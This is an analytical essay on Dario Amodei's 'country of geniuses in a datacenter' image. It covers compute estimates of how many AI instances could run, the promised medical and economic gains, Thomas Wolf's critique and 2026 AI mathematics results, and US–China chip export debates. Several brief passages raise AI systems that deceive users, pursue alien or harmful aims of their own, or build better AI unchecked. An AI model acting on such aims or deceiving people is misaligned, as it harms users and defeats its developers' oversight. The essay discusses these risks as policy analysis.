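# The "Country of Geniuses in a Datacenter" as a National-Security Picture of AI Risk

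## The phrase, the arithmetic behind it and the vocabulary of national security

The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is an image of advanced artificial intelligence as millions of copies of one very capable AI model, running at once in the buildings that house its computers. It comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2024, mainly to describe the cures and economic growth such a country might bring. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei asked readers to assess the same country as a national security adviser would. The news site Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), presented this second essay as a sequel that Amodei wrote to "jar others". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he imagined the country's inhabitants working on weapons research, drone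 manufacture and intelligence. The definition hardly changed over this period, and Amodei copied it from the 2024 essay into the January 2026 one.

### Models and instances

The AI model that Amodei has in mind probably resembles today's large language models. A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The trained model is a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run many copies of it in parallel, giving each a task and letting it generate tokens one after another. Each running copy is called an instance.

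Training a large model takes so much more computing power than running one copy that the chips used for training can later run many copies at once. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how many for OpenAI's GPT-4, and *Counting AGIs*, a late-2024 post on the forum LessWrong, goes through his calculation. He put GPT-4's training at about 3×10^25 arithmetic operations over 115 days, which requires chips capable of about 3×10^18 operations per second. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter. He estimated that GPT-4 has 5×10^11 parameters, so each token takes 10^12 operations and the whole cluster can generate 3 million tokens per second. Allowing 10 tokens per second for each copy, a generous figure for everything one person writes, thinks and speaks, he arrived at 300,000 copies.

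The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, a rule of thumb that Dean (2025) uses in *Compute Forecast*, and generating text takes two. The chips that trained a model can therefore generate three times as much text as it was trained on in the same number of days. A model trained on D tokens in T seconds leaves room for 3D/(T·r) copies, each generating r tokens per second. With Davidson's numbers (D about 10^13, T about 10^7, r = 10), the formula gives his 300,000. It assumes that the chips run a model as efficiently as they train one, and usually they don't.

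### The six properties of powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the usual term "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction, and writes "powerful AI" instead. He defines it by six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
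2. It has all the interfaces of a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet. Through them it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them on its own, asking for clarification where a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for itself.
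5. The resources that trained it can run millions of instances, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or slow physical processes may hold it up.
6. The copies can each work on something different or all work together as human colleagues would, perhaps with some groups given extra training for particular jobs.

The part of the description up to the robots covers a single worker. The word "country" depends on how many workers there are, how fast they work and whether they cooperate. Anyone can check the first two with arithmetic because they depend on hardware, but cooperation is a claim about behaviour and can't be checked that way.

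The speed claim has a modest basis. Amodei observes in a footnote that the systems of 2024 could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. *Counting AGIs* cites averages of 238 words per minute for human reading and 52 for typing. If a page holds 500 words, a person needs about two minutes to read it and nearly ten to type it, so the models read some 60 times faster and wrote some 30 times faster, well inside Amodei's range. But people think faster than they type. A page in 20 seconds is about 33 tokens per second, only about three times Davidson's figure of 10 tokens per second for a person's whole verbal output. Much of the disagreement about how fast these systems "think" comes from comparing them with different human activities.

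### From chips to a population

*Counting AGIs* estimates how many AI instances could run by dividing the available computing power by the computing power that each instance needs.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, can perform 10^15 operations per second, by Dean's figure. One million such chips would together perform 3×10^20 operations per second if they achieved 30% of that rate in practice. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs 2×10^12 operations per token, so the chips could produce 150 million tokens per second. The operator could then run 15 million instances at 10 tokens per second each, or 1.5 million at 100 tokens per second.

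| Speed of each instance | Instances on one million chips | Chips needed for 50 million instances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens per second (Davidson's human pace) | 15 million | 3.3 million |
| 100 tokens per second | 1.5 million | 33 million |
| 1,000 tokens per second | 150,000 | 330 million |

Running more instances on the same chips means running each one more slowly. The definition combines "millions of instances" with "10x-100x human speed", but this hardware can only just run millions of instances at 10x. At 100x, it can run about as many instances as a mid-sized town has people. Running 50 million instances at 100 tokens per second would take about 33 times as much computing power as the million chips provide.

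A million chips is a realistic starting point. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, put the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic's at 1.19 million, each across many sites. The largest single site in May 2026 held about 760,000, and Epoch AI projected that several would reach a million later in the year. One million chips is therefore roughly one very large datacenter at the end of 2026. A datacenter of that size draws as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for San Diego.

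Thirty-three million chips is more than the leading company would have at the end of 2027 even in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Dean's forecast for that scenario, made in April 2025, was 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. But the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. If that trend holds, a 33-fold increase would take five doublings, or about three years.

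Most of the assumptions in the illustration make the population larger. It assumes that chips running a model achieve 30% of their theoretical rate, which is the top of the 5% to 30% range used in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. At 5%, the 15 million instances become 2.5 million. Developers also don't use all their chips to run finished models. OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between running them and research.

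Halving the number of instances also less than doubles the speed of each. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models why. To generate a token, a chip must read the model's parameters out of memory, which is slow, so it serves many requests together and reads the parameters once per batch. Smaller batches leave computing capacity idle, while larger ones slow down every request. The best batch size is the one at which reading and calculating take equally long, b* = pC/2B, where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the chip's operations per second and B the bytes it can read per second. With two bytes per parameter and Dean's figures for the H100, that comes to about 280 requests. Many of the country's "inhabitants" thus share one loaded copy of the parameters, so an instance is more like a stream of work than a machine.

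To go faster still, the operator splits the model across more chips. The chips then spend part of their time passing results to one another, and past a certain point adding more makes the model slower. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, generating at the highest attainable speed costs about three times as much per token as generating at the cheapest. The trade-off is steeper in Dean's worked example, which takes 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expected for 2027 and a model of ten trillion parameters. He finds that the chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each copy runs 30 times as fast, but the number of copies falls by a factor of 440, so total output drops from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. The figures in the faster rows of the table are therefore upper limits, and probably generous ones.

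The country's population also depends on what counts as one person, so any single figure is one point in a wide range. Epoch AI tried two methods on GPT-5, which it estimated was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. The first assumed that humans think at around 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which makes GPT-5's output equal to that of 80 million digital workers. The second used software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on each, so the same output equaled the work of between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that the model could already do. An older approach, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

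### Millions, 50 million, 100 million

Amodei's figure for the number of AI instances has grown. In October 2024 he wrote of "millions". In January 2026 he asked readers to imagine "say, 50 million people", all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. In June 2026 he described "a virtual country of 100 million geniuses", assigned in blocks of 10 million to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence, general science "and so on". He presented both later numbers as suppositions, without an accompanying calculation.

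The growth is hard to explain as a switch from counting copies to counting human-equivalents, because in January 2026 Amodei adds speed on top of the 50 million. The switch would otherwise fit, since five million instances at ten times human speed do the work of 50 million people, and *Counting AGIs* had already read the 2024 definition as effectively hundreds of millions of human-equivalents. In one sentence, Amodei describes AI systems operating "hundreds of times faster than humans" and says the country takes ten cognitive actions for each of ours. At ten to one, 50 million people do the work of 500 million. The million chips in the illustration supply 15 million human-equivalents however one divides them, so the January country is about 33 times too large for them, and the June country, if its people keep the same pace, is about 67 times too large.

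How much this matters depends on what the number is used to argue. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. Even 1.5 million fast instances with the abilities in Amodei's definition would far outnumber that workforce, so his basic point about scale still holds. A claim that 10 million instances could go to drone manufacture, with 10 million more for every other branch of the military, depends much more on the count.

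### Framing, securitization and analogy

Framing an issue as a matter of national security means presenting it as a threat to the state that security officials should assess and answer. The same facts about AI could be framed as a matter of industry, labour or science, and a different ministry would handle each. Comparing AI to a country makes the security framing easy to adopt, because governments already employ people to watch other countries.

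Securitization is a stronger notion. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), a founding work of the Copenhagen School of international relations. A speaker declares that something the audience values, typically the state or the nation, faces an existential threat that justifies measures outside the ordinary rules, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of normal debate. This declaration is what the three call a securitizing move, and the issue becomes a security issue only if the audience accepts it. The theory concerns how an issue acquires this status and leaves open whether the danger is real, so calling a warning securitization does not rebut it. Buzan and his colleagues did think that societies usually do better to handle their problems through ordinary politics.

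Amodei partly separates describing AI as a security threat from calling for extraordinary measures. In the January 2026 essay, he plainly describes AI as a security threat, but he also asks for government action to be as narrow as possible and warns that the attitude that "no action is too extreme" leads to backlash. In June he proposed mandatory testing modeled on aviation safety, which is ordinary regulation, and reserved stricter measures for a time when AI might look more like weaponizable nuclear material.

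The country analogy suggests more than the speaker may intend. Someone who hears of a new country of 50 million will also imagine a government, national interests, a border, and a population that will be about the same size next year. Amodei immediately concedes that the analogy is imperfect in one respect, since the geniuses' motives could lie anywhere between complete obedience and something alien. The population is also unlike a real country's, because whoever runs the datacenter can change it. Raising the speed of every instance from 10 to 100 tokens per second would remove at least nine tenths of the inhabitants in an afternoon, while the chips' total output would stay the same or fall somewhat. An adviser therefore can't look up the headcount and plan around it as they could for a real country.

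## The country as a source of cures and growth (October 2024)

*Machines of Loving Grace* presents the country of geniuses as a research workforce rather than a threat. Amodei explains at the start that he usually talks about risks because he thinks they are all that stands between humanity and a very good future. This essay describes that future, assuming everything goes right. He leaves aside when powerful AI will arrive (he thought it "could come as early as 2026" or much later) and asks what happens in the 5 to 10 years afterwards. He says he had written little about the benefits before partly because AI companies that list them can sound like propagandists. Amodei himself heads a company that sells AI, and he offers most of his predictions as guesses.

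### What limits extra intelligence

How fast the country would get things done depends on more than its population. Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that missing data and social friction would make it nearly useless. To find a position in between, he uses the economic concept of marginal returns, the gain from adding one more unit of something while everything else stays fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He asks what would limit progress once intelligence is plentiful, and lists five factors.

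The outside world limits how fast research can go. Cells grow at the same rate however clever the scientist is, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Human institutions also slow progress, through trial regulations, habits and the behaviour of governments. Physical laws set fixed limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

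The remaining limit is complexity. In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ grows in proportion to e^(λt), so a forecast stays useful for about (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ), where Δ is the largest tolerable error. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only 6.9/λ to that time, and another thousandfold improvement adds the same again. A country of geniuses could therefore forecast such a system only slightly further ahead than people can.

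Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over the years. Researchers might develop cell cultures that replace animal experiments, or build the bigger accelerator sooner. He thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, will probably happen, but will affect the rest of science less than people imagine because the other limits remain.

### How a century fits into a decade

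The essay's best-known claim is that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

He starts from the observation that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, namely broad tools and techniques such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He estimates that about one of these appears each year and that together they account for more than half of all progress in the field.

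He then argues that a shortage of talented researchers holds these discoveries back. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a gene editor. Successful projects have also tended to be small and unpromising at first, so money wasn't the main constraint. Amodei thinks that having many more creative researchers could increase the rate of discovery tenfold or more.

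This is the weakest step. Successful scientists also attract the best students and equipment, so their later successes result partly from earlier ones. And we can see the CRISPR delay only in hindsight. People overlooked one good idea for 25 years, but we don't know how many bad ideas a larger workforce would have had to test in the laboratory to find it.

The slow experiments are also an obstacle to a tenfold speedup. If a fraction s of a project's duration is unavoidable waiting, no amount of intelligence can make the project more than 1/s times faster, so a tenfold gain is possible only where waiting is at most a tenth of the current duration. But Amodei thinks most of the big discoveries don't depend on one another, so thousands of AI biologists could pursue many at once, and the number of discoveries per year could rise tenfold even if each one still took years.

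Amodei is open to getting 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of getting 100 years in one, although the average rate in the first case is at least as high. He assumes a roughly constant delay, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times. This delay would fit within a decade but is too long to fit within a year.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a huge study. A drug with a large effect might need only about a year from end to end. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. He expects AI to produce more drugs with large effects, which would make trials less of an obstacle.

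### What the geniuses do

In biology, Amodei imagines AI doing all of a biologist's work, not just analysing data, and he says people most often misunderstand this point. The AI would choose experiments, run them through laboratory robots or tell people which ones to do, "as a Principal Investigator would to their graduate students", and invent new methods of measurement. He expects it to make nearly all natural infectious diseases preventable or treatable, cut cancer deaths and cases by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

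Neuroscience follows the same pattern, and the goal is to cure most mental illness. The AI would develop drugs, tools for measuring and stimulating neurons, computer models of the brain and better behavioural therapies. Amodei adds that research on artificial neural networks already helps neuroscience, because experimenting on a network is much easier than cutting into an animal's brain.

He is less sure about economic development, where human constraints and complexity matter more. AI would plan disease-eradication campaigns, improve crops and advise finance ministries. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, at about $2,000 per person, to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five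 years and $12,400 after ten, while China's figure was about $13,000 when he wrote. The claim therefore holds only at about ten years, and only if the population hardly grows.

In peace and governance, Amodei imagines AI helping courts apply vague legal standards more evenly, telling citizens what benefits they are entitled to and looking for common ground between opponents. He also imagines every dissident having an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

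The last field, work and meaning, is about the people the geniuses would replace. Amodei expects people to stay employable for a while, because an AI that does 90% of a job makes the person doing the other 10% more productive. In the long run he expects that to end, and he doesn't know what economic system would come next, though a universal basic income might be a small part of it.

In all five fields, the inhabitants have tasks but no interests of their own, so they don't bargain over the cures or conduct a foreign policy. Amodei gets this result by assuming the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend. He writes that an aligned AI "would not want" to break laws or harm people to go faster, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". In January 2026, he described the essay as the dream of a civilization that had already dealt with the dangers.

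### The entente strategy

Amodei turns to states and their rivalries in the fourth field. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace as he expects it to favour health. Propaganda and surveillance are two of an autocrat's main tools, and AI is likely to improve both. He writes that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate" and concludes that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

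Amodei's plan is an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a then-forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) to more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The worst adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

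The national-security framing was already there in 2024, but the threat came from foreign governments and the geniuses were on the coalition's side. Amodei says that even a temporary lead would be worth having, and his forecast for biology may help explain why. If weapons research sped up as much, which he doesn't claim, a one-year lead would be worth ten years of research at today's pace.

Amodei's plan for distributing AI's benefits fits badly with his hopes for poor countries. In the chapter on development, he says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. But in the chapter on governance, the coalition offers those benefits in exchange for political support. He doesn't say what should happen to a poor country whose government declines, or to people living under the isolated adversaries.

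### Wolf's "yes-men" and the results of 2026

All of this depends on the inhabitants being able to make discoveries like CRISPR. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, doubted that they could. In early 2025, he argued in *The Einstein AI model* that current trends would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf wrote that he had been a straight-A student and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher, which he attributed to finding it very hard to doubt what he had learned. He thought AI developers were building "very obedient students, not revolutionaries", and testing them on exam questions with known answers.

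Wolf and Amodei both believe that one or two big discoveries a year drive most scientific progress, and both use CRISPR as an example. Amodei sees the 25-year delay as evidence of a shortage of clever people. Wolf thinks there was enough cleverness, but someone had to ask whether what everybody understood as a bacterial defence could be something else. He saw no sign that language models did this. He wrote that they had "all of humanity's knowledge in memory" and still hadn't produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts.

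That last claim is now out of date. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The papers cover 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through examples until one breaks the conjecture. The other 79% needed some other kind of argument.

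Some of those arguments connect distant subjects. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding the trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model's new uses of his trick come close to one part of Wolf's own description of a paradigm shift, which is applying a known thing to "the entirely different concept of ZZ".

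The most famous result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, where earlier mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver. Its paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, but, as Leech and colleagues point out, describes the main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

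Wolf anticipated this. In a postscript he said he was "quite convinced" that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but that this wouldn't count. His standard for mathematics was to connect unrelated fields and so propose a fruitful new area of research. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his comparison to the board game Go, in which playing brilliantly is impressive but inventing the game is harder. The 2026 results meet the first half of his standard, because they connect unrelated fields. The closest to a fruitful new area is a counterexample OpenAI published in May 2026 to a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. According to The Decoder, human researchers adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture, which makes it a useful new method but still far from a new field.

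Wolf's charge that AI models are too obedient has held up less well. He wanted a system that would ask "What if everyone is wrong about this?" In October 2026, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Computer scientists had relied heavily on this conjecture, which holds that certain logic puzzles cannot be solved much faster than by trying a number of cases that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size.

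A smaller case from physics is stronger evidence that a model can be more than a yes-man. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, collected research problems that his colleagues had solved but never published, so that no model could have memorised the solutions. Each takes a leading physicist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. The Chinese news site Huxiu later gave the score as 49 out of 50, at less than $3 a problem. On a few problems the model disagreed with the human answer and kept disagreeing after the researchers showed it that answer. Several of the physicists then checked their work and found small mistakes, as Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports.

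Wolf's objection still holds on the matter of who asks the questions. Frank (2026) observes in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people gave the AI systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest mathematical successes up to August came from problems posed by Paul Erdős. The October list was far broader, but someone still gave it to the model. Solving open problems, however hard, doesn't replace the better test Wolf had suggested, which is to train a model without knowledge of some recent discovery and see whether it asks the questions that led there.

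The record in physics doesn't clearly strengthen his case, because it can't show whether the models lack imagination or only data. Huxiu finds that AI has taken over calculations with a checkable answer but has not yet led a major discovery in physics. Amodei's list of limits predicts the same thing. Quantum gravity lacks experiments that could decide between theories, and more intelligence doesn't supply them.

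Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for Amodei because its research doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to enrol. The 2026 results are good evidence that the country's inhabitants deserve to be called geniuses, but only weak evidence that medicine will speed up tenfold. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he has no doubt that uses would follow if mathematicians came to understand the "clever new ideas" in them.

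Wolf's remaining point matters less for the cures themselves than for the tools that Amodei expects to drive the whole acceleration. People have already asked how to stop Alzheimer's disease or a particular cancer, and a workforce that only answers questions could make a lot of progress on them. But before CRISPR became a gene editor, a list of biology's open problems was unlikely to include the question of what else a bacterial immune system could be used for.

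## One country of geniuses or two: the argument over chips (January 2025 to February 2026)

Amodei's plan of October 2024 included keeping advanced chips from the adversaries of a democratic coalition. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, and after R1 came out the share price of the chip designer Nvidia fell by about 17%. Many people now doubted that restricting China's supply of chips could work, because a Chinese company seemed able to get close to the best American models so cheaply.

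Later that January, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper training made export controls more important. These are government limits on selling goods abroad, in this case AI chips and the machines that make them.

### Why cheaper training doesn't mean fewer chips

His argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. He suggests that spending ten times as much may be the difference between a model at the level of an undergraduate and one at the level of a PhD student. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing, and he guesses that the amount needed falls by a factor of four each year. Because smarter models are so valuable to them, companies put these savings into training better ones, and they raise their budgets as well. At the Council on Foreign Relations'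 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in March 2025, he estimated that spending was growing something like tenfold a year.

Amodei thought DeepSeek was right on this trend. V3 performed about as well as American models 7 to 10 months older. Because costs were falling fourfold a year and V3 was perhaps a factor of two behind the American frontier, he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much to train as the American models of a year earlier. Those models hadn't cost billions either; Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's $6 million paid for a single training run. The company reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had.

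R1 impressed him less. It added a second stage of training that rewards the model for reasoning its way to correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. This stage was so new that even $1 million spent on it brought large gains, which several companies could afford. He expected fewer companies to be able to afford it once spending reached hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

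He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips, and export controls would determine whether China had them too. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $10 billion or $100 billion. The chips DeepSeek reportedly had cost about $20,000 each, so a million of them would cost about $20 billion.

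If China got its millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. Amodei didn't expect that balance to last. He thought that even if both sides had equally good AI, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything. If China didn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have such models. Their lead might then last, because AI can help build smarter AI.

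The argument is weakest on how long a chip shortage can hold a country back, because efficiency gains also help the country that is behind. If reaching a given level of ability takes a quarter as much computing power each year, a country with k times less computing power can reach it about log k / log 4 years after the leader. A twofold or threefold shortage, Amodei's guess for DeepSeek, gives a delay of 6 to 10 months, close to the 7 to 10 months he observed. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with 11 times China's computing power. That gives a delay of 21 months if China's computing power does not grow, or about a year if it triples every year. Both figures assume that the two countries discover the same efficiency improvements at the same time.

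### Whose geniuses

In the January 2025 essay, Amodei writes of "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", in the plural, and counts them by state. Several American companies would each have the chips for one, but he calls that world unipolar because they would all be on the same side. Each population of AI workers thus has a nationality, and the danger comes from the other side's population. Counting this way leaves out the question of who inside the United States would give the orders.

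In a footnote, Amodei says he wants to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science, medicine or quality of life. But a limit on chips can't restrict only military uses, because instances looking for a cancer drug would run on the same hardware as instances planning a drone attack.

Anthropic soon used the image in its dealings with governments. It compared the coming systems to "an entirely new state" of highly intelligent people appearing on the global stage in its statement on the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. It said they could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. It wanted future summits to deal first with keeping democracies in the lead, and second with the security risks of AI, including systems that deceive their users.

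On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. Anthropic called the country of geniuses a "useful conceptual framework" and asked the government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset". The submission listed four of the six properties in Amodei's definition but left out the millions of fast copies and their ability to work together.

Anthropic wanted the government to control exports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The H20 was poor at training but good at generating text, which the new reasoning models do a lot of. Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. Buyers in a middle tier of countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic suggested lowering that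 threshold. It also asked for more money for the agency that enforces the controls, and for 50 gigawatts of new power for American AI by 2027. Together these measures would increase the number of AI "geniuses" the United States could run and limit the number China could run.

The predicted dates became firmer. In its public summary of the submission, Anthropic cites *Machines of Loving Grace* for the expectation that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", though the essay had been far less definite. A few days after the submission, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70 or 80 percent confident of getting there within two to four years.

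### A lead with two uses

Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, asked Amodei in early 2025 how AI progress would turn into national power. Amodei asked him to imagine a new country of 10 million people, each as capable as a Nobel laureate in every field. He said they would speed up the economy and science, and could also analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones.

He also gave Schneider a reason for export controls that had more to do with safety than with power. If America and China are level, he said, neither can risk slowing down. If America is two years ahead, it can use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. It could gain the lead by going faster, but then it would have less time to be careful. Export controls widen the gap without taking away that time. He thought this worked better than seeking an agreement with Beijing because one law can bind all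 American companies, while between the two states there is "Hobbesian international anarchy".

The safety argument is better than the one about dominance, but the two involve conflicting uses of the same months. In the essay, the lead lasts because AI systems keep building better ones, and six months of caution would interrupt that process. The safety argument also depends on someone making the American companies stop and use the time, which export controls don't do.

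At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei imagined the 10 million geniuses in Antarctica and said people would want to know whether an existing country owned them, whether individuals could misuse them, and what the geniuses themselves intended. He thought it unsafe to assume that AI systems would do exactly what their designers wanted. He also called export controls the most important policy for American national security in any area, but they address only the question of ownership. An American country of geniuses with harmful aims of its own would be dangerous even if China had no chips.

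### Davos

American policy then moved the other way. Anthropic praised much of the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, but still had to ask for strict export controls. Around the turn of the year, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Amodei attacked the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes him comparing it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a line he repeated in his essay that month. PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy'* includes his reason, that these models are "essentially cognition" and are heading towards a country of geniuses. He asked the audience to imagine 100 million geniuses under the control of one country or another.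 That was ten times the figure he had given Schneider a year earlier and twice the figure in his January essay.

The comparison with nuclear weapons depends on every step of the January 2025 argument, because a nuclear weapon is dangerous on delivery, while a company must buy a great many H200s and train a model before it has anything comparable. According to Analytics India Magazine, Amodei also doubted that selling American chips abroad strengthens American influence by getting other countries to build on American technology, and he said AI shouldn't be treated like an ordinary product.

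### Why not both?

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why America and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses.

Amodei's first worry was that attack might be easier than defence, in which case either side could destroy everything. His second was that the two sides might not know whose AI would win. Nuclear deterrence is stable because both sides know what a war would do. With AI, each side might put its own chances of winning at 90%, which would make a fight much more likely.

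Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. Each will settle for no less than it expects from fighting, p − c, where p is its own estimate of its chance of winning and c is the damage it would suffer. A peaceful division exists only if the two demands add up to 1 or less. If both put p at 0.9 and c is 0.1, each demands 0.8 and no division satisfies them. Nuclear weapons keep the peace by making c enormous. On this reasoning, two countries of geniuses are a problem less because they are equal than because neither can measure the other's strength.

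A clear American lead would remove that uncertainty, but it would also give China a reason to act before the lead became permanent. Amodei told Patel that if democracies committed themselves to overthrowing every authoritarian government, those governments would take destabilising steps at once. China's leaders might see a lasting unipolar world as much the same threat.

His third worry was repression. If the world splits in two, one half could become a high-tech dictatorship that is very hard to displace.

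Patel objected that all this would count against letting AI spread anywhere. Amodei replied that it will spread eventually and that the starting position is what matters. He expected countries to negotiate rules for AI at some point, openly or not, and wanted democracies to have the stronger hand when they do. Patel doubted there would be such a moment. He thought everyone would keep getting more AI, and pointed out that the internet had favoured authoritarian countries more than people expected. Amodei thought there would be thresholds, such as a level of hacking skill that makes every computer system transparent unless the other side has an equivalent defence. He admitted he didn't know which threshold would be critical, or whether there would be only one.

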